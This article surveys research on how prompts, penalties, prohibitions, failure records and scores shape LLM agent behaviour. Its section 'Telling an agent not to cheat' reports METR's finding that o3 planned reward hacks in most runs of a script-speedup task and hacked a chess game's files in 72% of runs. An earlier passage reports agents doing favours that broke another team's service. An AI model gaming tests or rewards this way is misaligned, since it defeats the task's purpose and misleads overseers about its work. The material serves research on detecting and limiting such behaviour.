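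The penalty test used GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, for both agents and had 20 runs with 10 tasks each. In every task the obvious change would break the third team's service, but a safe alternative existed. The researchers compared a penalty for harmful favours with two kinds of feedback given after a change had caused errors. Raw feedback listed the files edited in the last round, and causal feedback identified the exact code that had broken the tests. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

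| | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Safe favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Choudhury and colleagues attribute part of this to a drop in helping, but that can't explain most of it, because total favours fell by 14 while harmful ones fell by 34. The agents also did safe favours more often. Causal feedback prevented almost as much harm as the penalty and led to 31 more safe favours, but it only arrives after something has broken.

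These agents also read their test scores after each task and kept a history of earlier tasks, so the effect of the penalty may come partly from reports of lost points and not only from the announcement. The result also comes from a single model. In the main experiment, Claude-Sonnet-5.5 agents did almost no harm even without a penalty, with rates between 0% and 1.4%.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested plain rules on a mix of safe and risky tasks. Without an extra rule, Bob did favours in 86% of the tasks. When the prompt told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, Alice stopped asking Bob directly, but he could still read her requests in the shared channel. He did favours in 61% of the tasks, with the same rate of harm. Telling agents to complete only their own task was more effective and stopped the favours entirely. Bob still finished all his own work, but Alice had no reviewer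 available and finished none of hers.

### Tips and threats

If a promised tip changes the output, that must be because of associations the model learned in training, and these can differ between models.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested tips on 11 tasks such as detecting sarcasm, judging grammar and solving school maths problems. They ended the prompt with a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response, or with "I won't tip by the way." The models were GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. These are some of the accuracies:

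| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

For GPT-3.5, the sentences made no more difference than starting the prompt with "Hello" or ending it with "Thank you", both of which gave 78.0%. The smallest Llama model gained 10 points from a $1 tip, but it also gained almost 8 when the researchers rephrased the question as a command. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights, got worse with every increase in the tip. Its 8-point loss doesn't fit well with Salinas and Morstatter's suggestion that larger models are less sensitive to such additions.

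The results are too old to predict what a tip would do to a current model, but they show that a larger promised reward needn't have a stronger effect than a smaller one, or even an effect in the same direction. The experiment included no real threats. The closest was "I won't tip", which lowered accuracy in all four models, slightly in some and substantially in others. If adding a tip or a threat improves a model's results, it is worth also testing an irrelevant sentence, which may work just as well.

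### How a prohibition can make a word more likely

In ordinary text, a word that has appeared once often appears again, and language models learn this pattern. The instruction "Do not say Paris" tells the model to avoid the word, but mentioning the word can also make the model more likely to use it. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound.

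Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured both influences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and measured the probability that the model would give that answer, which the paper calls semantic pressure. Rana then added an instruction to each prompt, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", and had the model answer each one 16 times.

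The forbidden word appeared in 5% of the answers when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. The fitted curve is

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where P₀ is the original probability and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it would certainly have used. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

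The prohibition often failed, but it helped with likely words. Combining Rana's figures for successes and failures gives an average drop of 56 percentage points in the probability of high-pressure words. For words with an original probability below 20%, the average effect was close to zero, because the prohibition slightly lowered the probability in most prompts but raised it by 41 points in the few that failed. A developer who forbids an unlikely word therefore gains very little and sometimes causes the model to use it.

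Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. Naming the word raised its probability, an effect called priming, in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In the other failures, the prohibition lowered the probability too little or left it about the same, so weak suppression explains more failures than priming does.

Rana also looked for the cause inside the model, which processes text in 28 successive layers. With and without the prohibition, the forbidden word only became likely in the last six. There, the small neural networks that follow attention pushed towards the word in both successes and failures. In failures, they pushed harder, and attention pushed against the word less. Rana then took the model's internal state in these late layers from a run without the prohibition and inserted it into a run with the prohibition.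 The word became more likely in the successes, as expected, but less likely in the failures. In the failures, the prohibition had therefore strengthened the late layers' push towards the word.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied how the effect changes when other text follows the prohibition. Each of their 5,000 prompts contained a topic, the words "Do not mention" with a forbidden word, and up to 1,024 tokens of further text. That text was related to the topic, grammatical filler or a repetition of the surrounding content. They measured the probability that nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, assigned to the forbidden word.

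Most of the models showed some rebound, which was strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. When the researchers switched off individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Most of these heads were in the middle layers, whereas Rana found the decisive differences in the last layers of a different model.

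The white-bear results are weaker evidence than Rana's. Their main measure compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the prohibition with its probability after a long passage of text. The word could be more likely early because the prompt had just mentioned it, even without "do not". Several of the models also were not trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to obey. Rana compared each prompt with and without the prohibition, in a model trained to follow instructions. However, a prompt that names the word without forbidding it would have isolated the effect of "do not" more cleanly.

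### Telling an agent not to cheat

Developers of agents usually want to forbid an action, such as changing the tests so that broken code passes. This is a form of reward hacking, getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The experiments on single words can't show how agents respond to such a prohibition, because an agent can repeat the word "cheat" without cheating.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested such instructions on OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The task was to make a script for training a language model run faster. For each version of the prompt, METR ran the model 20 times and counted how often its first output contained a plan to reward hack. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes the experiment, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results:

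| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| "Please do not cheat." | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 70% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the script | 70% |

With 20 runs each, these differences amount to two or three runs and could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that asking for the intended methods made cheating more common. But a strong reduction in cheating would have been visible, and no instruction produced one.

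METR showed o3 one of its own reward hacking plans, from a different task, and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" ten times out of ten, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

In a chess task, the same kind of instruction had a large effect on o3. The agent had to beat a much stronger chess program and could edit the game's files. Under the plain instructions, o3 hacked the game or tried to in 72% of runs. Adding "Please don't cheat" reduced this to 12%, although runs in which it only planned or hinted at a hack rose from 10% to 24%. A more specific request not to modify the board reduced attempts to 25%.

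In a simplified version of METR's script task, o3 proposed a reward hack in 98% of runs with no added instruction, and a general request not to cheat hardly helped. It behaved better when the prompt gave copying the reference solution as an example of cheating. So naming a forbidden action can help where a general prohibition doesn't, even though naming a forbidden word can backfire. But this isn't a dependable rule, because the general wording worked better in the chess experiment. All these figures come from a model released in early 2025, and the rates for current models may be very different.

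### Choosing the wording

The announced penalty in the `median` example, 10 points for each failed test run, doesn't tell the agent what to do when it can't find a repair. A better version would be:

"Edit only the file that contains `median`. Run the tests after each edit. If you cannot make them pass, reply 'blocked' and include the last error."

The final sentence gives the agent an acceptable alternative to a bad repair. This kind of wording had the largest effects in Moon's and Kim and Jung's tests, but those tests used short questions, so it may not affect a coding agent in the same way. It could also make the agent give up too often. After a similar line, Moon's checkpoints declined 91% of the questions, including many they could have answered, so a developer should check how often the agent replies "blocked" on jobs it can do.

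The first sentence limits what the agent may edit, like the rule that ended favours between Alice and Bob. It has the same drawback, because the agent can't finish a repair that requires a change elsewhere. If such repairs matter, the developer can let the agent request access to another file and have a person or a program decide whether to grant it.

A developer who wants to change how cautious the system is should set the threshold in code and test it on questions like those the system will receive. Changing the penalty in the prompt from "10 points" to "100 points" is unlikely to have a predictable effect.

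To keep a model from using a word, Rana suggests describing the desired output or naming a broader category, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". This is plausible when the name itself primes the model, but Rana didn't test it. If a word must never appear, a program should check the output. If an agent must not change the tests, the harness can make the test files read-only, and the prompt can then explain why the agent's edit failed.

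## Recording a failure so that the model does not repeat it

A failure record should make the model less likely to repeat the failed action, because it includes the error message. But it also includes the exact text of the action, and language models tend to repeat text already in their context. Researchers can find out which effect is stronger by comparing the action's probability before and after the failure.

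### Corrective gain

Gumaan calls the result of this comparison the corrective gain. It is the drop in the log-probability of the failed action *a* once the harness has recorded it together with the error message *o*:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

If G is positive, the failure record made the action less likely, as intended. If G is negative, the record made repetition more likely.

A failure record adds the text of the action to the context and also the information that the action failed. To separate the two, Gumaan measured the action's log-probability a third time, after a neutral message such as "Call recorded." This gives two terms:

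copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message)) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error message)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message))

They add up to −G. The record works only if the meaning term is negative and large enough to outweigh any copying.

Suppose an agent has to look up a colleague. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the agent writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the tool rejects the unknown argument. The table starts from an assumed log-probability of −25 nats for the wrong call before the attempt and applies Gumaan's average results for SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights.

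| Context | Log-probability of the wrong call | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −25.00 | 1 in 72 billion |
| After the call and a neutral message | −3.31 | 3.7% |
| After the call and the error message | −1.08 | 34% |

The copying term is 21.69 nats and the meaning term is 2.23 nats, so the corrective gain is −23.92 nats. The starting value is invented, and the final probability depends heavily on it. If the call had started at −30 nats, the same increase would have left it with a probability of only 0.2%.

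### Results for six small models

Gumaan's first results, from August 2026, cover six open models from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The models have 135 million to 1.7 billion weights and were all trained to follow instructions. The main test was a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as reading files, finding contacts and sending messages. To test every model on the same errors, Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format.

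The corrective gain was negative for all six models, and for at least 90% of the items in each. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token, which means each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

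Gumaan then checked what the models would write under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. No model would have written the failed call before the attempt. Afterwards, the models reproduced it exactly on an average of 19% of the items. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated 27% to 43% of the calls. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B repeated none, even though their corrective gains were clearly negative.

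The copying term accounted for 83% of the rise in log-probability. The meaning term was also positive, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because error messages often repeat the names of the tool and the argument.

A second test used short Python functions with a single error, like the shifted index in `median`, and real output from the Python interpreter. The three models that Gumaan tested had an average gain of −73.55 nats, but functions are much longer than tool calls, and the gain per token was again about −1 nat. Here the error messages did push the models away from the faulty program, but only weakly. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term was −0.67 nats and the copying term was 71.02.

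Copying also raises the probability of the correct action, which shares most of its text with the failed one. In the office test, the correct call's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call's rose four times as much.

Larger SmolLM2 models did better, with the gain rising from −23.92 nats for the smallest to −13.91 for the largest. This happened because the copying term shrank, not because the larger models responded more strongly to the error message. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out a single model can move this point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against using it as a prediction.

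### How the failed text leads to copying

Gumaan found that rewording the error message changed little, as one would expect if the failed text causes most of the problem. Cutting the message to the name of the error, or adding the tool's full definition and a hint, changed the failed call's log-probability by less than 0.3 nats. Quoting the call a second time inside the error message raised it by 0.71 nats, and recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.33. When the transcript contained a different failed call instead, the log-probability was 13.71 nats lower than with the standard record.

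Gumaan attributes the copying to induction heads, a kind of attention head that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head finds where the current text appeared earlier in the context and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

In the `median` repair, the faulty and correct lines are:

`return (s[n // 2] + s[n // 2 + 1]) / 2`

`return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2`

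The failed line and the correct line both start with `return (s[n // 2`. Once the model has written this much in a new attempt, an induction head can match it to the failed line in the transcript, where the next token was `]`. The head then makes `]` more likely, although the correct line continues with ` - 1`. If the model writes `]`, the match gets longer and the rest of the faulty line becomes more likely too. This explanation fits the results, but Gumaan didn't confirm it by examining the models' attention heads.

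Python error reports can make the copying worse, because they normally quote the line that failed. The model then reads the faulty line twice, once in its own action and once in the error.

### Moves the model wanted to play

Gumaan created the errors used in the August study, so many were actions the models would hardly ever have chosen, which weakens the results. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), an October follow-up, shows how much this matters. It tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A move could fail by being illegal, or by being legal but losing the game.

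With moves that Gumaan had altered or picked at random, the average gain was −1.38 nats per token, and almost all of the effect again came from copying. But only four of the eight models clearly showed the effect. The results for three others could be due to chance, and for Llama-3.2-1B the record made the failed move less likely. The effect in Qwen3-0.6B was so strong that leaving this model out would roughly halve the average. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for losing ones, though the losing moves came from only 23 positions.

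Gumaan then tested failing moves that each model ranked among its top three, and so was likely to make by itself. The average gain for these moves was 1.34 nats per token, so the record did reduce repetition. Gumaan also grouped all the moves by their original probability, in an analysis not planned in advance. The table gives the share of moves that the models would have played under greedy decoding.

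| Probability before the attempt | Before the attempt | After the standard record | After a description that omits the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing a move into the transcript raised its probability if it had been unlikely and lowered it if it had been likely, so the recorded moves ended up with similar probabilities. Any change to the context would cause some of this, because extreme values tend to become less extreme. But describing the failure without including the move had a much weaker effect, so the text of the move must be partly responsible.

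An agent's real failures are mostly actions it was likely to take, since it chose them. The standard record may therefore help with such actions, and the rise from 0.06 to 0.54 probably overstates the danger. The record still fails often, since the models would have repeated 38% of their favoured moves. Gumaan has not tested whether tool calls follow the same pattern.

The follow-up also gives some evidence that the copying begins in pretraining. Gumaan measured the same model, OLMo 2 1B, after each stage of its training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, already had a negative gain of −0.52 nats per token. Training on example answers changed this little. The next stage, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, brought the gain to −0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero. Other training recipes or larger models may give different results.

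### Do larger models have the same problem?

Two other groups tested larger models, but with uncorrected mistakes. Their tests resemble Gumaan's test with the neutral message, because the context includes the earlier answer but doesn't identify it as wrong.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They inserted wrong answers into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier answers or as suggestions from the user. In those three models, accuracy fell by 38% on maths problems about shapes and by 40% on coding problems. These figures seem to average the two kinds of wrong answer. When the wrong answers appeared as the model's own, accuracy fell by 37% and 36%. Each model was tested on only 43 maths problems and 50 coding problems, and it had already failed the coding problems once.

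The seven other models were open ones with 2 to 9 billion weights. Nam and colleagues gave them graduate-level science questions with four options, and presented a randomly chosen wrong option five times as the model's earlier answer. When the models then answered wrongly, they chose that option in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. A model's original accuracy on a question hardly predicted how well it resisted the wrong answer.

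*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a much simpler task. The prompt listed words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an old error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

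Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers among the model's earlier answers rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but the effect occurred even in models with more than 200 billion weights. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but became less accurate as more of them were wrong.

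Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken these models' habit of continuing a pattern. The models may also work on each new turn more independently because the context leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

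However, reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost accuracy in Nam and colleagues' tests, even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The difference may come from the tasks, since adding a number is easy to do from scratch, while an earlier answer to a hard problem can look like useful information.

More realistic tasks also show signs of the problem. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. Gumaan cites XiangqiBench, a 2026 test in which frontier models played Chinese chess. In one version, moves rejected by the program made up a third of all calls in failed games and about a fifteenth in successful games. The models may have been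 repeating rejected moves, but weak play would also produce many illegal moves.

So wrong answers in the context influence larger models, at least when nobody corrects those answers. These studies can't show whether a clear error message would outweigh that influence. Measuring the corrective gain would answer this directly. Gumaan estimates that this takes only a few hundred computations per model, but it requires access to the model's log-probabilities.

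### A case where feedback helped

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, gave agents feedback before an action ran. They turned earlier runs into a graph that connects each action to those that followed it. They then trained a small neural network on this graph to recognise six kinds of error, including repeated actions, illegal actions and actions whose preconditions were not yet met.

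When the agent proposes an action, the network checks it against the recent steps. If the network predicts an error, the harness adds a warning to the context and the model chooses again. The warning names the type of problem but doesn't suggest a correct action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on four benchmarks of household tasks, text games, science experiments and travel planning. They report that the share of tasks completed (the pass ratio) improved by 14.69% on average.

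The rejected action remains in the context when the model chooses again, so the failed text doesn't always cancel the benefit of feedback. This fits the games results, because the agent had proposed the action itself and must have given it a fairly high probability. Warning the agent before it acts also saves a step and prevents any damage the action would have done. But Zheng and colleagues' main result is task success, which doesn't measure how often the agents repeated a rejected action.

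The warnings are sometimes wrong. The network identified the correct category for 62% to 93% of actions, depending on the benchmark and agent. A false warning could lead the agent to abandon a good action.

### Comparing the remedies

Gumaan also let small models act freely with different kinds of failure record. In the office test, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. In the games, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M each played eight rounds of every game with each kind of record. All runs used greedy decoding. "Repeats" is the share of failed actions that exactly matched an earlier failed action in the same run.

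| What the harness does after a failure | Office tasks solved | Repeats in office tasks | Repeats in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the failed action and the error | 42% | 31% | 72% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed actions | 58% | 24% | 71% |
| Describes the failure without the action | 33% | 16% | 75% |
| Deletes the failure and retries | 33% | 80% | 94% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the failed text | 42% | 8% | 3% |
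| Describes the failure and blocks the failed text | 33% | 7% | 0% |

With 24 tasks, the difference between 42% and 33% is only two tasks.

#### Describing the failure

The harness can replace the failed call with a short description, such as "attempt 1 failed: find_contact, an argument name was not recognised". It can build this description from the error type without querying the model again. In the tool-call measurements, the replacement removed 76% of the rise in probability that the standard record caused. In the Python test, it made the faulty program less likely than before the attempt.

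The results were weaker when the models acted freely. Repeats in the office tasks fell from 31% to 16%, which could be due to chance, and repeats in the games didn't fall at all. The description stops the model from copying the action, but the rest of the context still contains everything that led to it. The description can also remove evidence that the model needs, especially if the problem was one specific value in the call.

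#### Blocking the failed text

The sampling software can also prevent the model from writing the failed text again. When the model has reproduced all but the last token, the software sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would be too strict, because the corrected call usually starts the same way.

Blocking was the most reliable way to stop exact repeats, but it didn't make the models choose better actions. In one office task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote the same faulty `write_file` call five times with the standard record. With blocking, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In the games, the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models replaced one illegal move with another.

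The developer also has to decide which actions to block, and blocking is suitable only for those that would certainly fail again. A coding agent often has to rerun the same test command after changing the code, and a call that failed because of a network problem may work the next time.

#### Telling the model not to repeat itself

Gumaan told the model that some earlier calls had failed and that it should change a failed call before trying again. This instruction had almost no effect on the failed call's log-probability, and the small drop in repeats could be due to chance. Gumaan compares this with prohibitions that make a forbidden word more likely by naming it, but the comparison isn't quite right because the instruction didn't name the failed call.

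With the instruction, the agent solved 14 of the 24 tasks, compared with 10 without it. Gumaan doesn't explain the difference. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general, and it is easy to try, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent repeated failures.

None of the other changes helped the agent solve more tasks. One reason is that 18% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's actions were ordinary sentences instead of the tool calls the harness required, and changing the failure record can't fix that. A more capable model might make better use of the steps it saves by not repeating itself.

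#### Shortening the history

Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B could continue correctly. This worked well because the model needed only its last total and the list of numbers. Dropping older turns could remove important information from a coding agent's context, such as the result of an earlier test.

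Telling models to check their earlier answers at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks lengthened the transcript and filled the context window sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new errors during the check.

Developers who train their own models can also train them on conversations that contain wrong answers and reward them for answering correctly anyway. Nam and colleagues did this with three small models. When the context contained earlier wrong answers, these models were 43% more accurate on average than models trained without such conversations. But they didn't reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

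### Why a clean retry can repeat the mistake

In a clean retry, the harness deletes the failed action and its error, then queries the model again. This removes text that the model might copy, but it produced the most repeats in both of Gumaan's studies. Deleting the failure restores the exact context from before it, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context, so the model writes the same action again.

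The 80% in the table is close to the highest possible value. The first failure in a run can't count as a repeat, so an agent that makes the same failed call five times has a repeat rate of four out of five, or 80%.

Other work recommends retrying in a clean context, without the failed attempt. According to Gumaan, Yang's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that a failed attempt left in the context makes further errors more likely. Yang fitted a model of this effect to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt as in a clean context. Treating three attempts as independent would overestimate the chance of success by 17.4 percentage points.

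The two findings are compatible if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the simplified `median` repair, where the faulty line had a probability of 60% and the correct one 30%, greedy decoding picks the faulty line every time. With random sampling, three clean retries have a 66% chance of producing the correct line at least once. If leaving the failure in the context lowered the correct line's probability to 15%, three retries would have only a 39% chance, so clean retries would be better.

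If the model initially gives the correct line a probability of only 0.1%, removing the failed attempt from the context and retrying is nearly useless, even with random sampling. The model then needs new information, and the deleted error message may have been the only source of it.

A clean retry therefore makes sense when the model sometimes finds the right answer and the software samples at random. Otherwise the harness has to change the context without reproducing the failed action. A short marker might be enough. In Gumaan's probability measurements, "[attempt 1 failed]" reduced the likelihood of a repeat at least as much as a description of the error did, although Gumaan didn't test the marker with an agent acting freely.

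### Rewriting the `median` failure

For the `median` repair, the harness could replace the faulty line and the full error report with this record:

"Attempt 1 failed. For the input [1, 3], the new return line read past the end of the list. The harness restored the original file."

The harness should describe the failure by stating which input caused the crash and what went wrong, without quoting the faulty code. It must also restore the file, because otherwise the model will read the faulty line again as soon as it opens the file. It should write the description immediately, because editing the transcript later would waste some of the server's earlier computation.

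The description leaves out how the agent calculated the two positions, and that detail might have helped it find the mistake. The standard record could work better for a model that was already likely to write the faulty line, as it did for favoured moves in the games. A developer can compare the two versions by running the same tasks with each and counting how many the agent solves and how often it repeats a failed edit. The harness can save the original line in a separate log, so a person can examine the failure without putting the line back into the model's context.

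## Whether models learn from scores in their context

An error message describes a problem, whereas a score only gives a result a value, such as 0.6 for a program that passes three of its five tests. In in-context reinforcement learning, a model receives its earlier attempts at a task together with their scores and tries to do better. The procedure is a loop:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the task description and all earlier attempts with their scores. At the start there are none.
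2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A program, a person or a language model scores it.
4. The harness adds the attempt and its score to the record and returns to step 1.

In the `median` repair, the record after one round might contain the faulty function followed by "Reward: 0.6", because the function passes only the three of five tests that use lists of odd length. Any improvement has to come from the context, but the context contains both the attempts and their scores, and the attempts alone might be enough.

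### Gains from repeated, scored attempts

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that models do learn from the scores. Their prompts contain an instruction as well as the scores. In one version, the harness alternates between asking for a response completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that earns a higher reward. In another, the model chooses between the two instructions.

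They tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. In a separate query, GPT-4.1 also scored each step 0, 1 or 3 depending on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. They compared the loop with several other methods, including Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, and Reflexion, in which it writes a lesson after a failure.

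| Method | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| One attempt with short reasoning | 6% |
| One attempt with long reasoning | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Many independent attempts | 49% |
| Scored attempts, model chooses the instruction | 84% |
| Scored attempts, alternating instructions | 90% |

The number of attempts can't explain the gain, because independent attempts solved only 49% of the problems even though the researchers used the true answers to pick the best attempt at each.

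The gains on other tasks were smaller. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100 with the loop, compared with 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. In a creative writing task, an automatic judge preferred the loop's texts to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons. With open models on problems from two maths competitions, the loop beat the better of Self-Refine and Reflexion in four of eight comparisons, tied in three and lost in one.

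These comparisons show that the loop is useful, but the other methods differ from it in more than the score. Song and colleagues also tested one version with every score set to 0 and another that removed the scores and always asked for a different response. Both did worse than the full loop. However, the zeros falsely labeled good attempts as failures, and the version without scores also lacked the instruction to build on earlier attempts. They didn't test whether random or reversed scores would have worked just as well.

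Their best evidence for learning from scores comes from a task where the model couldn't know the answer. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training and had to write their abstracts. The score was ROUGE recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that also appears in the model's version. After 200 rounds the loop reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so the model could have raised its score just by writing longer abstracts. That would still count as learning if the scores caused the change, but showing this would require a control with random scores.

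They also measured attention in Qwen3-32B while it read attempts with randomly assigned scores of 1 or 10. In 29% of the attention heads they examined, attention to an attempt correlated with its score, compared with 5% expected by chance. More than half of these heads attended more to low-scoring attempts than to high-scoring ones. So the scores do affect the model's computation, but the effect in each head may be tiny, because with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant. The result also doesn't show that the scores improve the model's answers.

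### Changing the scores and keeping the attempts

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing controls in 2026. They tested Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The last two are sets of short Python problems. The model had 10 rounds per task in ScienceWorld and 50 per Python problem. In different runs, the harness gave it the true scores, reversed scores (the best attempt got the worst score), random scores or no scores.

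The model did clearly better with earlier attempts and their true scores in its context than with no earlier attempts. But it improved about as much when the scores were random or left out. With reversed scores, it did slightly worse on the Python problems, but still much better than with no earlier attempts.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from true scores. On HumanEval+, for example, the pass rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with no scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0.

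Each run in that experiment built up its own record of attempts, so the conditions could come to differ in their attempts as well as their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every condition used the same five attempts and only the scores differed. It covered six models: Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model attempted 60 Python problems, which gave 360 problem-model pairs. In 213 pairs, the attempts with true scores did not improve on an empty context. In 133, they did, but random or reversed scores worked at least as well. True scores did better than an empty context, random scores and reversed scores in only 14 pairs.

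The count of 14 pairs probably understates how useful the scores are. Chance alone should put true scores first in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or roughly 49. The much lower count suggests many ties, which the researchers counted against the scores. For instance, if a model solves a problem every time under all three conditions, true scores can't show any benefit.

#### The leave-one-out measure

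Results on whole tasks don't show what the model does with any particular attempt. Kwon and colleagues therefore measured how much more likely an attempt becomes when the context contains it. They computed its log-probability with ten attempts in the context, removed that one attempt, and computed it again:

ΔLOO = log π(τ | q, M) − log π(τ | q, M without τ)

Here τ is the attempt, q is the task with its instructions, and M is the record of ten attempts. LOO stands for "leave one out", and both log-probabilities are averages per token. A positive value means the model is more likely to write the attempt again when the record includes it.

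Suppose the record contains ten attempts at the even-length line in `median`, and one of them is the faulty line, which has 20 tokens. With only the other nine in the context, the faulty line has an average log-probability of −0.600 nats per token. With all ten, the average is −0.184. The difference, ΔLOO, is 0.416, so each token is on average about 1.5 times as likely. Over 20 tokens, the probability of the whole line rises from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 40.

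The starting value in this example is invented, but 0.416 is what the researchers measured in Qwen-3.5-9B for the lowest-scoring attempt when the context contained no scores. They then added true scores, or reversed the score of the one attempt they were measuring:

| Score in the context | ΔLOO of the worst attempt | ΔLOO of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
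| Reversed | 0.474 | 0.145 |

All the changes are in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. A low score makes the worst attempt less likely, and a false high score makes it more likely. But the largest change from adding a score is 0.058, or 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. The difference between a true and a reversed score is 0.114, or 27% of that effect. Showing a failed attempt with a low score therefore still makes it more likely than leaving it out, which is consistent with the copying of failed actions described in the previous section.

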